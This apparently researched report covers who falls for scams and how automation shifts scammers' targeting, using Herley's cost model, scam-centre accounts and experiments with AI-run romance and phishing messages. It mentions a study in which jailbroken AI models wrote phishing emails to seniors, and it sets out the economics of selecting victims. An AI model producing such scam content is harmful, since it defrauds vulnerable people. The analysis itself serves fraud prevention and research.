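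Some very old victims probably depend on others to report for them. In the FTC's 2024 data, someone else filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over, a much higher share than for any other age group. The median loss in the reports filed by others was $6,000, more than three times the median for all reports in that age group. Perhaps relatives notice or report only large losses. An 85-year-old victim with a failing memory may never appear in the data if nobody else sees their bank statements.

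### Repeat victims in the offenders' own records

Fraudsters also keep records of the payments they receive. *Fraud victimization across the lifespan* (DeLiema, Langton and colleagues, 2024) merged four databases of payments that 1.33 million Americans sent in response to mail scams over 20 years. Because a payment appears there whether or not the victim complained, shame and forgetfulness can't distort the results as they distort complaint data.

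The researchers found that, compared with victims in their fifties, those in their seventies and eighties were 9% more likely to be victimized again, while those aged 18 to 29 were 24% less likely. *Aging and Mass Marketing Fraud*, an earlier abstract on the same project, suggested that repeat victimization might explain why older people lose more even though they report fraud less often.

A difference of 9% sounds small, but it can build up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a victim in their fifties has a 60% chance of paying again after every payment. If the chance of paying again is always *p*, the expected number of payments is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*):

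- Victim in their twenties, *p* = 46%: about 1.8 payments
- Victim in their fifties, *p* = 60%: 2.5 payments
- Victim in their seventies, *p* = 65%: about 2.9 payments

The oldest of the three would make about 1.6 times as many payments as the youngest. In the FTC's 2024 data, the median loss for people in their seventies was about 2.4 times that for people in their twenties. On these assumptions, the additional payments would explain part of the difference, and larger payments would have to explain the rest.

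Everyone in the study's records had already paid at least once, so the results can't show who is most likely to pay in the first place. They also concern scams by post, and people who answer sweepstakes letters may be quite unlike people who answer texts from strangers. Still, the study is better evidence on repeat victims than any complaint database can offer, and it points to a modestly higher risk in old age.

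Fraud victims may be targeted again through recovery scams, in which an offender offers to get the lost money back for a fee, often while posing as a law firm or a government official. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. People aged 60 and over filed 2,529 of these complaints and reported losses of $541 million, nearly half of the total for victims whose age was known. These sums may include money lost in the original scam, in which case they overstate the losses from the recovery scams themselves. Still, the complaints show that people who have just learned they were deceived remain targets, perhaps easier ones, because the offender can offer what they most want.

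### How much a loss hurts

The same loss does different damage at different ages. Suppose two people each lose $20,000. One is 35 and can save $200 a month, so she replaces the money in a little over eight years, well before she retires. The other is 75, has no wages and was using those savings to pay for heating and repairs, so he has to live on less for the rest of his life. The FTC has called the losses of older adults "life-changing", and ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* notes that this is especially true for retirees.

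Victims sometimes get money back if they act fast. An FBI team asks banks to freeze transfers before the scammer can withdraw the money. In 2024 it did so in 2,651 incidents and froze $469 million of the $651.5 million involved, or 72%, according to the FTC. The frozen money was less than 3% of all the losses people reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) that year.

This help is least likely to reach people in the costliest scams. A victim who believes for two months that an investment is growing doesn't call the bank on the first day. Cryptocurrency payments are usually impossible to recall, and complaints that mention cryptocurrency account for 56% of the losses that people aged 60 and over reported to the FBI in 2025.

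Young and poor victims have less to lose but can end up in debt. In a task scam, a common type of job scam, people perform simple tasks in an app and watch their supposed earnings grow. Then they learn that they must pay a deposit before they can withdraw anything. Someone looking for work may have to borrow that deposit. The FBI also describes investment scammers who offer loans so that victims will invest more. A 25-year-old who borrows $5,000 and loses it still owes the money plus interest, and may have a damaged credit record. Complaint data record the amount lost but not whether the victim borrowed it, so they can't show how common this is.

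Some of the worst harm to young people causes little financial loss, so a ranking by money lost would put these victims near the bottom. People under 20 filed 11,316 sextortion complaints with the FBI in 2025 and reported losses of $1.3 million, about $115 per complaint. An offender who demands more images, or threatens violence to get them, can do great damage without taking any money. The FBI says shame and fear often keep victims from asking for help.

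DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues found that older fraud victims had less wealth outside their homes than similar people who had not reported fraud, but found no measurable effect on victims' mental or physical health. The health finding seems to conflict with the research cited earlier, in which 65% of fraud victims reported a serious non-financial harm. One possible reason is that their survey grouped all kinds of fraud together, so many small losses could have hidden the effects of a few disastrous ones. The researchers recommended that future work separate victims by the type of fraud and the amount lost.

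Kathy Stokes, who directs fraud prevention at AARP, says the effect on older adults is often catastrophic, and mentions strained family relationships and emotional and health problems. A complaint that Novak quotes shows how a scam can strain a family. A Michigan woman in her seventies lost $175,000 to someone who posed as the actor Johnny Depp. The scammers told her to keep the payments secret from her family, whose help a victim in her position needs to recover from the loss.

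## Which traits and circumstances predict giving in to a scam?

Most of the research is on older people. Among them, the best-supported predictors of giving in to a scam are weaker cognitive ability and little knowledge of scams. Loneliness and money trouble also seem to raise the risk, though perhaps only for scams that promise company or money. All of these predictors are fairly weak, and even together they leave most of the difference between people unexplained.

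### A survey of known victims

US postal inspectors sometimes intercept and return payments mailed to fraudsters. The return addresses on the envelopes identify victims who may never have complained to anyone. DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Do older adults' “routine activities” increase fraud risk?*, surveyed 905 people at such addresses, with a mean age of 75, about five types of fraud. In the previous year, 49% had lost money to a fake prize or grant, 43% to a fake product or service, 31% to a fake investment, 20% to a fake charity, and 12% to someone posing as a romantic partner, relative or friend.

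Respondents reported more types of fraud if they were older, lonelier, more willing to take financial risks, or unlikely to be able to come up with $2,000 in an emergency. People who answered unknown callers, stayed on the line with telemarketers, opened all their mail, entered sweepstakes or played the lottery also reported more types. People who were more active online reported fewer. Living alone, having little social contact and rarely asking for financial advice made no difference.

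Loneliness mattered even though living alone did not. The two can differ, since a widow with close friends may feel less lonely than a man in an unhappy marriage. DeLiema and colleagues suggest that the quality of relationships may matter more than the amount of contact.

The full paper, *The Effects of Risky Behaviors and Social Factors* (DeLiema, Gao and colleagues, 2024), gives effect sizes for the 823 respondents aged 60 and over. It counts incidents instead of types of fraud, and respondents averaged 7.6 incidents in a year. The table shows how the expected number of incidents changes with each characteristic when the others stay the same.

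| Characteristic | Comparison | Incidents multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Playing the lottery | Buys both tickets and scratch cards, or neither | 1.50 |
| Loneliness | One point higher on a three-point scale | 1.46 |
| Risky routines, such as answering unknown callers | One point higher on a four-point scale | 1.44 |
| Financial fragility | Could not find $2,000, or could | 1.30 |
| Willingness to take financial risks | One point higher on a five-point scale | 1.14 |
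| Online activity | One point higher on a four-point scale | 0.86 |

These effects multiply. Suppose one woman often feels lonely, could not come up with $2,000, and buys lottery tickets and scratch cards. Another hardly ever feels lonely, has savings and never gambles. They are two points apart on loneliness, so the factor of 1.46 applies twice, and the model predicts roughly 1.46 × 1.46 × 1.30 × 1.50 ≈ 4.2 times as many incidents for the first woman.

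The two analyses have different results for age. In the full paper, people in their seventies and eighties reported no more incidents than people in their sixties. The shorter brief includes about 80 people under 60 whom the paper leaves out, so its age effect may come partly from them. The two also measure different outcomes. Someone who pays the same fake charity ten times has ten incidents in the paper but only one type of fraud in the brief.

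Like the fraudsters' own payment records, the survey covers only households that had already paid a scammer, so it can't show who becomes a victim in the first place. This affects the finding about living alone, because the survey could miss much of the protection that living together provides. If a husband throws away a fraudulent letter before his wife sees it, the couple never enters the sample. The finding about online activity has a similar problem, because the researchers found these victims through the post.

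About a third of respondents reported no fraud in the past year. Someone else in the household may have sent the money, or the respondent may have forgotten sending it or still believed the prize was real.

### Ratings, reports and field tests

Surveys like this one rely on people's own reports of whether they have lost money to fraud. These reports concern real losses, but they omit fraud that victims don't recognise or admit, and they don't separate susceptibility to scams from exposure to them.

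Other researchers ask people to rate invented offers or ask about their attitudes to scams. *Fraud Prevalence and Prospective Prediction of Fraud Victimization* (2026) points out that studies often use such measures as a substitute for fraud itself. Everyone sees the same material, which removes differences in exposure. But someone who calmly rates a sweepstakes letter may behave differently when a caller says the prize expires tonight.

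A group can score as less susceptible to scams yet report more fraud. *Susceptibility to Scams in Older Black and White Adults* (Han, Barnes and colleagues, 2021) matched 296 Black and 296 White Americans by age, education, sex and cognitive ability. Black participants scored as less susceptible, a difference about equal to being 16 years younger. Yet in the survey of 905 victims, Black and Hispanic respondents reported more types of fraud than white respondents, although the difference by race was smaller and less certain in the full paper. Han and colleagues note that scammers may target some groups more aggressively.

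Field tests come closest to real scams, because researchers run a harmless imitation on people who don't know it is a test. *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* (Yu, Mottola and colleagues, 2023) describes a field test of 644 older people in the Chicago area, whose mean age was almost 86. The researchers invented a government agency, the "US Retirement Protection Task Force", and contacted participants by post, email and telephone about unusual activity on their retirement records. An agent on the telephone then asked for personal information.

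Most participants (441) neither answered the calls nor rang the agency. Another 97 responded but were sceptical, and 106 (16.4% of all participants) went along with the agent. Nearly three quarters of those 106 gave personal details, and the rest raised no doubts. Among the 203 people who spoke to the agent, just over half went along. The participants were mostly white, well-educated women, and nobody asked them for money, so these rates may not apply to other groups or to requests for money.

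### Cognitive ability and its decline

People with weaker cognitive ability do worse on all three kinds of measure, but the difference is modest. In *Vulnerability to Financial Scams Among Older Adults* (2020), Beach, Czaja and colleagues asked about 500 people aged 60 and over to rate six scam offers, such as a sweepstakes win and a fake Medicare message. Those with weaker memory, reasoning and processing speed found the offers more credible. In *The psychology of the internet fraud victimization of older adults* (2022), Shang, Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies and cited one that found a correlation of −0.30 between cognitive ability and susceptibility. That means cognitive ability accounts for about 9% of the variation in susceptibility scores (0.30² = 0.09).

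*The Role of Cognition, Personality, and Trust in Fraud Victimization* (Judges, Gallant and colleagues, 2017) compared 51 self-reported fraud victims with 100 non-victims in Ontario, none of whom had a diagnosis of cognitive impairment. Victims rated their own language, memory and attention 0.65 standard deviations lower than non-victims did. The paper reports that a score ten points lower made someone about eleven times more likely to be a victim, but this looks like an error, because its odds ratio of 0.93 per point implies that the odds roughly double (1 ÷ 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 2.1). Victims also rated themselves after the fraud, which may have made them less confident in their mental abilities.

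Several studies followed older people over time, which helps show what precedes susceptibility to scams. In *Poor Decision Making Is a Consequence of Cognitive Decline among Older Persons* (2012), people whose cognition had declined faster over about five and a half years were later more susceptible to scams. The result was almost the same among the 334 participants without cognitive impairment. Slight decline may therefore matter before a doctor or relative would notice it.

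Low scam awareness can also come before dementia. Patricia Boyle and colleagues at Rush University in Chicago gave 935 older people a scam-awareness questionnaire. Over an average of six years, 151 of them developed Alzheimer's disease and 255 developed mild cognitive impairment, according to Lincoln Daily News (2019). Each one-point drop in awareness was associated with a 56% higher risk of Alzheimer's, with a plausible range of 21% to 101%, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (2019). Boyle suggests that poor awareness may be a very early sign of the disease. But 84% of participants did not develop Alzheimer's during the study, and the questionnaire measured attitudes, so losing money to a scam does not establish that someone has the disease.

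Mild cognitive decline might be riskier than severe decline, because a scam works only if the victim can follow the story and make the payment. *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability* (Ueno, Daiku and colleagues, 2021) found some support for this in Japan. Among 50 people with cognitive decline, those with milder decline rated themselves as more vulnerable, though people with more severe decline may be worse at judging their own vulnerability. The group as a whole scored no higher than 51 people without decline, so the study doesn't show that mild decline is riskier than none.

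In *Practical judgment in aging* (2026), a study of 93 older people, those who had noticed a decline in themselves but had no diagnosed impairment scored as more vulnerable to exploitation than those with no such complaint. People with mild cognitive impairment did not stand out. The groups did not differ on a separate scam questionnaire.

The Chicago field test suggests another explanation, which is that dementia may make people less likely to speak to a scammer but more likely to give in once they do. Only 19 of the 82 participants with dementia spoke to the agent (23%), compared with 184 of the other 562 (33%). But 15 of those 19 went along with the agent (79%), compared with 91 of the 184 (49%). The two effects nearly cancelled out, and 18% of people with dementia and 16% of the others went along overall. Nineteen people are too few for firm conclusions, but if the pattern is real, a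 more persistent caller would remove much of the protection of not answering the phone.

### Loneliness, money trouble and crises

Loneliness predicted more fraud in the survey of known victims, and lonelier people found scam offers more credible in the study by Beach and colleagues. Loneliness made no difference in the field test, where the average score on a five-point scale was 2.3 for people who ignored the agent, 2.2 for those who doubted it and 2.3 for those who went along.

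These results could all be right if loneliness mainly makes people susceptible to scams that offer companionship, such as romance-baiting. The victims in the survey had mostly answered promises of money or affection, whereas a call about a retirement file offers no companionship. Fraud may also cause some of the loneliness, since a victim who hides payments from her family may well feel more alone afterwards. The survey measured both at once, so it cannot show which came first.

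It is also unclear whether money trouble is a cause or an effect of being scammed. Financially fragile victims reported 30% more incidents, and earlier research cited by DeLiema and colleagues linked fragility to scams involving fake jobs, grants, loans, lotteries and investments. Someone who can't pay the rent has a reason to hope that a grant is real, but the scam itself may have left some victims short of money. The field test found no effect of fragility, but it included only 27 fragile people and would probably have missed an effect if there was one.

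Being short of cash is different from having a low income, since a household that earns well may have no savings. Richer people may also attract more scammers. *The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad review, reports mixed results for income. In a British survey, people with household incomes above £50,000 were almost twice as likely to report fraud as those below £10,000, while a Dutch study of nearly 3,000 people found no relationship.

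There is less evidence on recent crises. *The role of social-psychological factors of victimity on victimization of online fraud*, a Chinese study, found that victims had more negative life experiences and less social support than other people. A bereavement or job loss could plausibly make people easier to deceive for a while, but as Hanoch and colleagues note, surveys rarely measure stress at the time of the scam. Victims surveyed a year later may be calm again.

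### Personality, trust and overconfidence

Low self-control is the personality trait most consistently linked to falling for scams. Hanoch and colleagues cite several large surveys that found this link, including one of more than 6,000 people in the Netherlands and one of more than 11,000 internet users. Many scams impose a deadline, which makes them more effective against people who act before they think. The Chinese study also found that victims were more impulsive.

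A general taste for risk is a less reliable predictor. It had the smallest harmful effect in the survey of known victims, and other studies have had conflicting results on whether it matters. In experiments with fake sweepstakes letters and investment offers, people's willingness to respond depended mainly on how risky and how rewarding the particular offer looked to them. A cautious saver who moves money to a "safe account", for example, believes he is avoiding a risk.

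Judges et al. found that fraud victims were slightly less conscientious than non-victims and slightly lower in honesty-humility, a trait that covers sincerity and modesty. Neither trait predicted who had been defrauded once the researchers accounted for cognitive ability.

General trust in other people does not consistently predict who gives in to a scam. Victims and non-victims in Ontario were about equally trusting, as were the three groups in the Chicago field test, but victims in the Chinese study were more trusting than non-victims. Shang and colleagues cite research in which credulity mattered more than general trust. The two differ because someone can believe that most people are honest and still notice when a caller is lying.

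Whether knowledge protects people from scams depends on the kind of knowledge, and the evidence on financial literacy is mixed. In the field test, people who went along answered 73% of the financial literacy questions correctly, compared with 80% for the sceptics. Other studies in the review by Hanoch and colleagues found that financial literacy made no difference or was associated with more fraud. In a Spanish survey of more than 6,000 people, those with better financial knowledge encountered more fraudulent offers but were no better protected against them. Knowing about compound interest doesn't help much against someone posing as a police officer, and it may make people too sure of their judgement. In one of the American studies that followed older people, overconfidence about finance predicted susceptibility.

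Knowledge of scams themselves looks more useful. People who went along with the fake agency had the lowest scam awareness, even after the researchers excluded everyone with dementia. *In their own words* found that, among people who had encountered a fraud attempt, 15.3% of those who used knowledge about fraud to judge it became victims, compared with 35.6% of those who did not. Some of this gap is probably circular, because a person who was completely taken in had no reason to check for signs of fraud.

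All of this evidence comes from scams that people ran. People who rely on spelling mistakes to recognise a scam will be less protected against an outside agent that writes fluently, but knowing that no real agency takes payment in gift cards will still help.

### Different scams select different victims

Each scam appeals to a particular want or fear, so there is no single type of victim. Victims of investment fraud often have money and some confidence about using it. In more than 11,000 records from the British financial regulator, cited by Hanoch and colleagues, far more victims were men than women, and the chance of being a victim rose with income. In several studies, better-educated people also report more investment fraud.

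Prize scams offer a large reward for a small fee, much as a lottery does. This may be why lottery players in the survey of known victims lost money more often. In experiments, people with less education were more willing to answer a fake sweepstakes letter. Investment scammers and sweepstakes scammers could therefore have quite different victims, even if both promise wealth.

Romance scams offer affection, and the most likely risk factors are loneliness and impulsiveness. The evidence on sex is contradictory. A review of romance scam studies found women at greater risk, but men reported more dating fraud in a Dutch survey. Some romance scams combine affection with other appeals, such as money. Hanoch and colleagues describe a divorced 82-year-old engineer whose online girlfriend said they would inherit $15 million if they married. He sent her more than $900,000 in ten weeks, and did not believe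 his bank's president or an FBI agent when they told him it was a scam. He was already worth about $12 million, so poverty can't explain why he gave in. A psychologist later found that he had early cognitive decline and severe depression.

Threat scams don't depend on an unmet want. Callers who posed as investigators convinced a 44-year-old neurologist at one of India's top hospitals that she was under arrest, watched her continuously by telephone and video, and took about $300,000. Her education didn't protect her, and a career may even give a scammer more to threaten. The survey of known victims provides little information about such people because its questions were mostly about scams that promise something good, and a profile based on victims of prize and romance scams could easily miss them.

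### Can a profile pick out the next victim?

The table compares the main predictors across the three kinds of measure.

| Predictor | Ratings of offers or attitudes | Self-reported fraud | Field test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker cognitive ability | Higher risk | Higher risk in Ontario | Sceptics scored highest, but the difference was no longer clear without people with dementia |
| Low financial literacy | Higher risk | Mixed | Higher risk, but not clearly so without people with dementia |
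| Little knowledge of scams | Often part of the measure itself | Higher risk | Higher risk |
| Loneliness | Higher risk | Higher risk among known victims | No difference |
| Financial fragility | Little evidence | Higher risk, cause unclear | No difference, but few fragile people |
| General trust | Little evidence | Mixed | No difference |

Cognitive ability comes closest to predicting susceptibility in every study. Knowledge of scams was the clearest predictor in the field test, which deserves extra weight because it recorded behaviour. But that test used one imitation scam on one unusually old and well-educated group, so its negative result for loneliness doesn't rule out that loneliness makes people more likely to fall for other frauds.

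None of the predictors explains much. The model in the full paper by DeLiema and colleagues accounts for 23% of the variation in how often known victims lost money, and the model by Judges and colleagues accounts for about 18% of the variation in who had been a victim. Both percentages come from the same people used to fit the models, and such models usually do worse on new people. Forgetting, embarrassment and luck also make the results less clear.

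Cognitive tests would miss some people who make poor financial decisions and flag others who make good ones. Hanoch and colleagues describe a study of more than 600 older people without dementia in which 24% made decisions markedly better or worse than expected from their cognitive scores.

Questionnaires about money do somewhat better. One 17-question scale covers financial worries and whether the person has someone to talk to about money. It separated 78 victims of scams and identity theft from 164 non-victims with a score of 0.80, which means that a randomly chosen victim would look riskier than a randomly chosen non-victim 80% of the time. That sounds accurate, but most people lose nothing to fraud in a given year. A meta-analysis that DeLiema and colleagues cite puts the yearly rate among older people at 5.4%, or 54 in every 1,000. A test of this quality might flag 72% of future victims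 and 28% of everyone else:

- Future victims flagged: 0.72 × 54 ≈ 39
- Other people flagged: 0.28 × 946 ≈ 265

Only about one in eight of the 304 people flagged would later lose money, and the test would miss 15 future victims. The real figures would probably be worse, because the victims in the study answered after the fraud, when they had more reason to worry about money.

The Association for Psychological Science's *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms* reports that two other psychologists, in a commentary on the review, call for research to "move beyond static profiles" and study how vulnerability changes over time. Profiles still have some use for groups. In the example, people the test flags are about six times as likely to lose money as people it doesn't, which could justify offering them free call blocking or a lesson on common scams. It would not justify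 freezing their accounts, because seven out of eight of the people flagged would not lose any money.

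## Whom would an automated scammer choose?

An automated scammer would probably still prefer people who have savings and reply readily, but it could also pursue many people whom human scammers leave alone. Profiles are poor predictors of who the next victim will be, but a scammer whose attempts cost almost nothing doesn't need accurate predictions. In 2026, gangs use AI to write and translate messages, while people still run the scams and handle the money.

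### When does it pay to approach everyone?

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats the choice of victims as a cost problem. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, calls a person viable if an attempt on them would end with the scammer getting their money. Let *d* be the share of people who are viable, *G* the net gain from each success and *C* the cost of each failed attempt. A scammer who approaches *N* people can then expect:

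*profit = N × [d × G − (1 − d) × C]*

This is positive if *d* × *G* is larger than (1 − *d*) × *C*. Moving everything that contains *d* to one side gives *d* × (*G* + *C*) > *C*, so approaching everyone pays if:

*d > C ÷ (G + C)*

Suppose a scammer earns $2,000 from each success and loses $20 on each failure, because a worker spends hours on messages that lead nowhere. To break even, the scammer must succeed with 20 ÷ 2,020, or about 1%, of targets. If software cuts the cost of a failure to $0.20, the break-even rate falls to about 0.01%.

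The same condition applies to any group the scammer can single out. The table shows how many people in a group must be viable for the group to be worth approaching.

| Gain from each success | Failure costs $20 | Failure costs $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $2,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| $20,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

When scams become cheaper to run, poorer people and sceptical people become worth targeting, because a small gain or a rare success can cover the cost of many failures. If one in 1,000 sceptical people would hand over $2,000, approaching all 1,000 loses the scammer about $18,000 at the higher cost per attempt and makes about $1,800 at the lower one. Richer people remain just as attractive, so cheaper scams increase the total number of people worth targeting.

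Most scammers have some idea of who is viable. Herley considers a scammer who, given one viable person and one who isn't, picks out the viable one 90% of the time. Suppose one person in 1,000 is viable and each success brings in $2,000. By Herley's formulas, if each failure costs $20, this scammer earns most by pursuing about 36% of the viable people and 1.5% of everyone else. The scammer leaves the other viable people alone because finding them would take too much time spent on people who never pay. If each failure costs $0.20, the scammer earns most by pursuing about 99% of the viable people and 64% of everyone else.

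Cheap attempts also make it easier for a scammer to keep going after a run of failures. A scammer who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first 1,000. Those failures would cost $20,000 at $20 per attempt, and the scammer may give up, but they would cost only $200 at $0.20 per attempt.

### Why scammers used to put off sceptical people

Herley's title refers to emails in which a stranger offers a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa. In one online collection of such emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Many people associate Nigeria with scams, so it seems an odd choice for a scammer who wants replies.

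Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes work. The worst outcome for the scammer is that someone corresponds for weeks and then backs out. Herley argues that an absurd story is useful because only the most gullible people reply to it. A more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but it would make less profit.

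The scammer's labour costs therefore gave sceptical people some protection. They never had to resist a skilled follow-up, because the first email put them off, as the scammer intended. If software answers the replies, pursuing a half-convinced person costs little, and the scammer has less reason to tell an absurd story. In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar makes a similar argument. He thinks people who felt too clever for the Nigerian prince scam should expect more sophisticated cons.

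Axios' *AI is perfecting scam emails, making phishing hard to catch* (2025) reports that clumsy grammar no longer gives scam emails away. This is only weak evidence that scammers now pursue sceptical people, since better grammar would help them deceive anyone.

### Small sums and small languages

In *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026), language models played both sides of a common marketplace scam, in which the seller offers free furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. The 1,200 conversations cost $18.12 to run, or about 1.5 cents each. At that cost, a scammer who takes $70 from each victim breaks even if about one person in 4,600 pays. If a worker paid $2 an hour spent 15 minutes on each conversation instead, the scammer would need about one in 140 to pay.

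The buyers in these figures were models that Squire had designed to be persuadable, so how often they paid is no guide to human behaviour. The conversations that ended in payment were also short, typically only three or four turns. Squire points out that a real scammer also needs a marketplace listing, an account that moderators don't delete and a way to move the money.

Accounts may cost more than conversations. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from romance-baiting gangs and found that the gangs often paid $70 to $100 for the identity behind a dating or social media profile. Platforms also close many accounts. Meta banned more than 6.8 million WhatsApp accounts linked to scam centres in the first half of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). If an $85 profile reached 500 people before a ban, it would add 17 cents to each attempt, more than ten times the cost of the conversation.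 The scammer would then need about one person in 380 to pay, which is still a smaller share than with the human worker, even before adding the cost of the worker's own accounts.

Small businesses may lose some of their protection for the same reason. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) argues that small and medium-sized companies no longer need to be individually valuable to become targets, because automated campaigns can cheaply research them and attack them along with everyone else.

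Speakers of smaller languages had a different protection. To defraud them, a gang had to find someone who spoke the language, and there were few potential victims from whom to recover that expense. In *Deceptive by Design*, written for C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates security threats, Di Girolamo (2026) examined software used by scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines. One program translates chats into more than 100 languages on 14 platforms. It also includes a role-play chatbot, which scammers can supply with knowledge of an industry to help them pose as experts.

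Such software lets a gang search widely for victims, as one worker's records show. In AP's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026), Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man, describes how traffickers took him to a scam centre in Myanmar, where he posed as a 28-year-old woman from Singapore. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people at once. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. The targets included a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, a widowed tailor in Kurdistan, a dairy farmer in Georgia and a security guard in Poland.

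Few of these people sound rich, and several probably speak languages that a scam centre in Myanmar would once have struggled with. But the records come from one worker, and not everyone who is targeted loses money.

Gangs still look for people who speak particular languages. The Reuters journalist Poppy McPherson reported in July 2026 on recruitment adverts that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) had linked to the scam industry. The adverts were for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Spanish, Italian, French, Swedish, Norwegian and English. Most of these are languages of rich countries. Perhaps gangs pay for a human speaker where victims have the most money to lose and rely on translation software elsewhere.

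### How romance-baiting gangs filter people

The interviews by Gressel and colleagues show what scammers look for when each target takes weeks of work. The insiders interviewed included low-level workers and 30 people in more senior roles, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

A Malaysian survivor said workers had to find out a target's name, age, city, job, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue. They estimated the person's money from their job, lifestyle and assets, and looked for loneliness, eagerness for connection, quick replies and a lack of scepticism. Gangs dropped people who had little money, rarely answered, kept raising doubts or didn't warm to the scammer.

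Automation would probably weaken some of these filters more than others. A program can keep writing to someone who answers once a week, and little is wasted if a doubter is never persuaded. The filter for money should last longer, because senior staff take over once the victim trusts the scammer. Suppose this last stage costs the gang $300 in staff time and works half the time. Each success then costs $600, so the stage is profitable only if the victim has more than that to lose, even if the earlier weeks of chat were free. Lonely people with no savings would still be poor targets for romance-baiting, though they might be worth approaching for a small scam that software could run alone.

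Software can also help with the filtering. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a tool that Seymour and Tully presented in 2018. The tool grouped social media users to find valuable targets who were likely to fall for phishing, then wrote messages about topics from their own posts. Between 30% and 66% of the targets clicked. Di Girolamo examined more ordinary business tools. One checks which telephone numbers are in use on apps such as WhatsApp. Another tracks emotional shifts in targets' replies, though managers probably use it mainly to check on their workers.

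Scammers also have reason to screen people because some apparent victims are scambaiters, who pose as victims to waste scammers' time. In Herley's model, scambaiters can do scammers a lot of damage by making real victims harder to find. Where victims are already rare, making them ten times rarer can cut the number a scammer finds by a factor of 1,000.

AI can also do the scambaiting. SC Media reported in August 2026 that AI personas created by a researcher, Mirian, had posed as victims in more than 1,000 conversations with scammers, which lasted seven or eight days on average. But *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes an arms race in which scammers use AI agents to tell scambaiters from real victims. Scambaiting also does less harm to a scammer who spends almost nothing on each conversation.

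### Lists of people likely to pay

A scammer who can buy a list of likely victims doesn't need to search for them. In the best-known American case, Epsilon, a large marketing company, agreed in January 2021 to pay $150 million to resolve a criminal charge over the sale of millions of consumers' data to people who ran mail fraud schemes. According to the US Department of Justice, for about nine years employees in one unit had sold these clients lists of people likely to respond to their letters.

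The names of people who have already lost money to scams are especially useful to scammers. Herley notes that someone who fell for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for an offer to recover the money. In Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), former scam worker Okindo says that the approaches he improvised with ChatGPT sometimes worked even on people who had been scammed before. Di Girolamo found that one of the programs let scammers track targets and pass them to one another, and McPherson reports that data trading has developed around the industry.

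Suppose one person in 20 on such a list would pay $2,000, compared with one in 10,000 in the general population. If a failed attempt costs $20, the scammer earns an average of $81 for each person on the list and loses almost $20 for each stranger. If it costs $0.20, the scammer earns nearly $100 for each person on the list and breaks even on strangers. Lower costs therefore make strangers viable targets, but people on the list remain far better ones.

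Scammers can also use marketing data to seem familiar to people they have never met. Schneier, in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, points out that data brokers sell information about almost everyone and that only governments could once carry out targeted attacks on individuals. A language model can turn this data into a personal message at very little cost.

### How well do automated scams work on people?

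Cheap attempts help a scammer only if some succeed. The closest test of a long scam is the seven-day experiment by Gressel and colleagues, in which 46% of the 22 participants did what an AI partner asked and 18% did what a human partner asked.

Participants thought they were in a study of how people form relationships online. They texted each of their two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers gave both partners the same kind of agenda, based on scammers' own playbooks. Software split the model's long messages, added small typing errors and delayed its replies to make it seem human. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app.

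Participants trusted the AI partner more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Some briefly suspected that it was an AI, but nearly all accepted its explanations. When it forgot a participant's name, for example, it apologised for being forgetful. One participant described the conversations as "almost addictive".

The size of the gap is very uncertain. With 22 participants, the two percentages correspond to roughly ten people and four, so if three people had chosen differently, the gap would have been half as large. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. They said they left for unrelated reasons, such as lack of time, but a real scammer would also lose people who stop answering. The researchers required daily contact, so they couldn't test whether the AI would have kept a stranger's attention without that requirement.

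The comparison with humans has further problems. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. The humans recommended a puzzle game and the AI recommended a productivity tool, which may have appealed to different people. Installing an app is also much less risky than sending money.

Most participants came from a university community and had degrees. Gressel and colleagues argue that these participants were probably more at ease with technology than typical victims, so the results could understate the danger to others. That is plausible, but the study can't test it. It does show that education and familiarity with technology didn't stop some people from trusting the AI for a week.

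In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link. One was an 85-year-old retired doctor who had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

The study had no younger group and no emails written by humans, so it can't show that older people are more susceptible or that AI writes better phishing emails. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received up to three messages within a few days, which may have made them more careful. Nobody lost money, and many people who click a bad link go no further.

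Even so, a click rate of this size could be profitable. If one click in 100 led to a loss of $2,000, about one email in 2,200 would succeed. The scammer would lose money if each failure cost $20 but make a profit if it cost $0.20.

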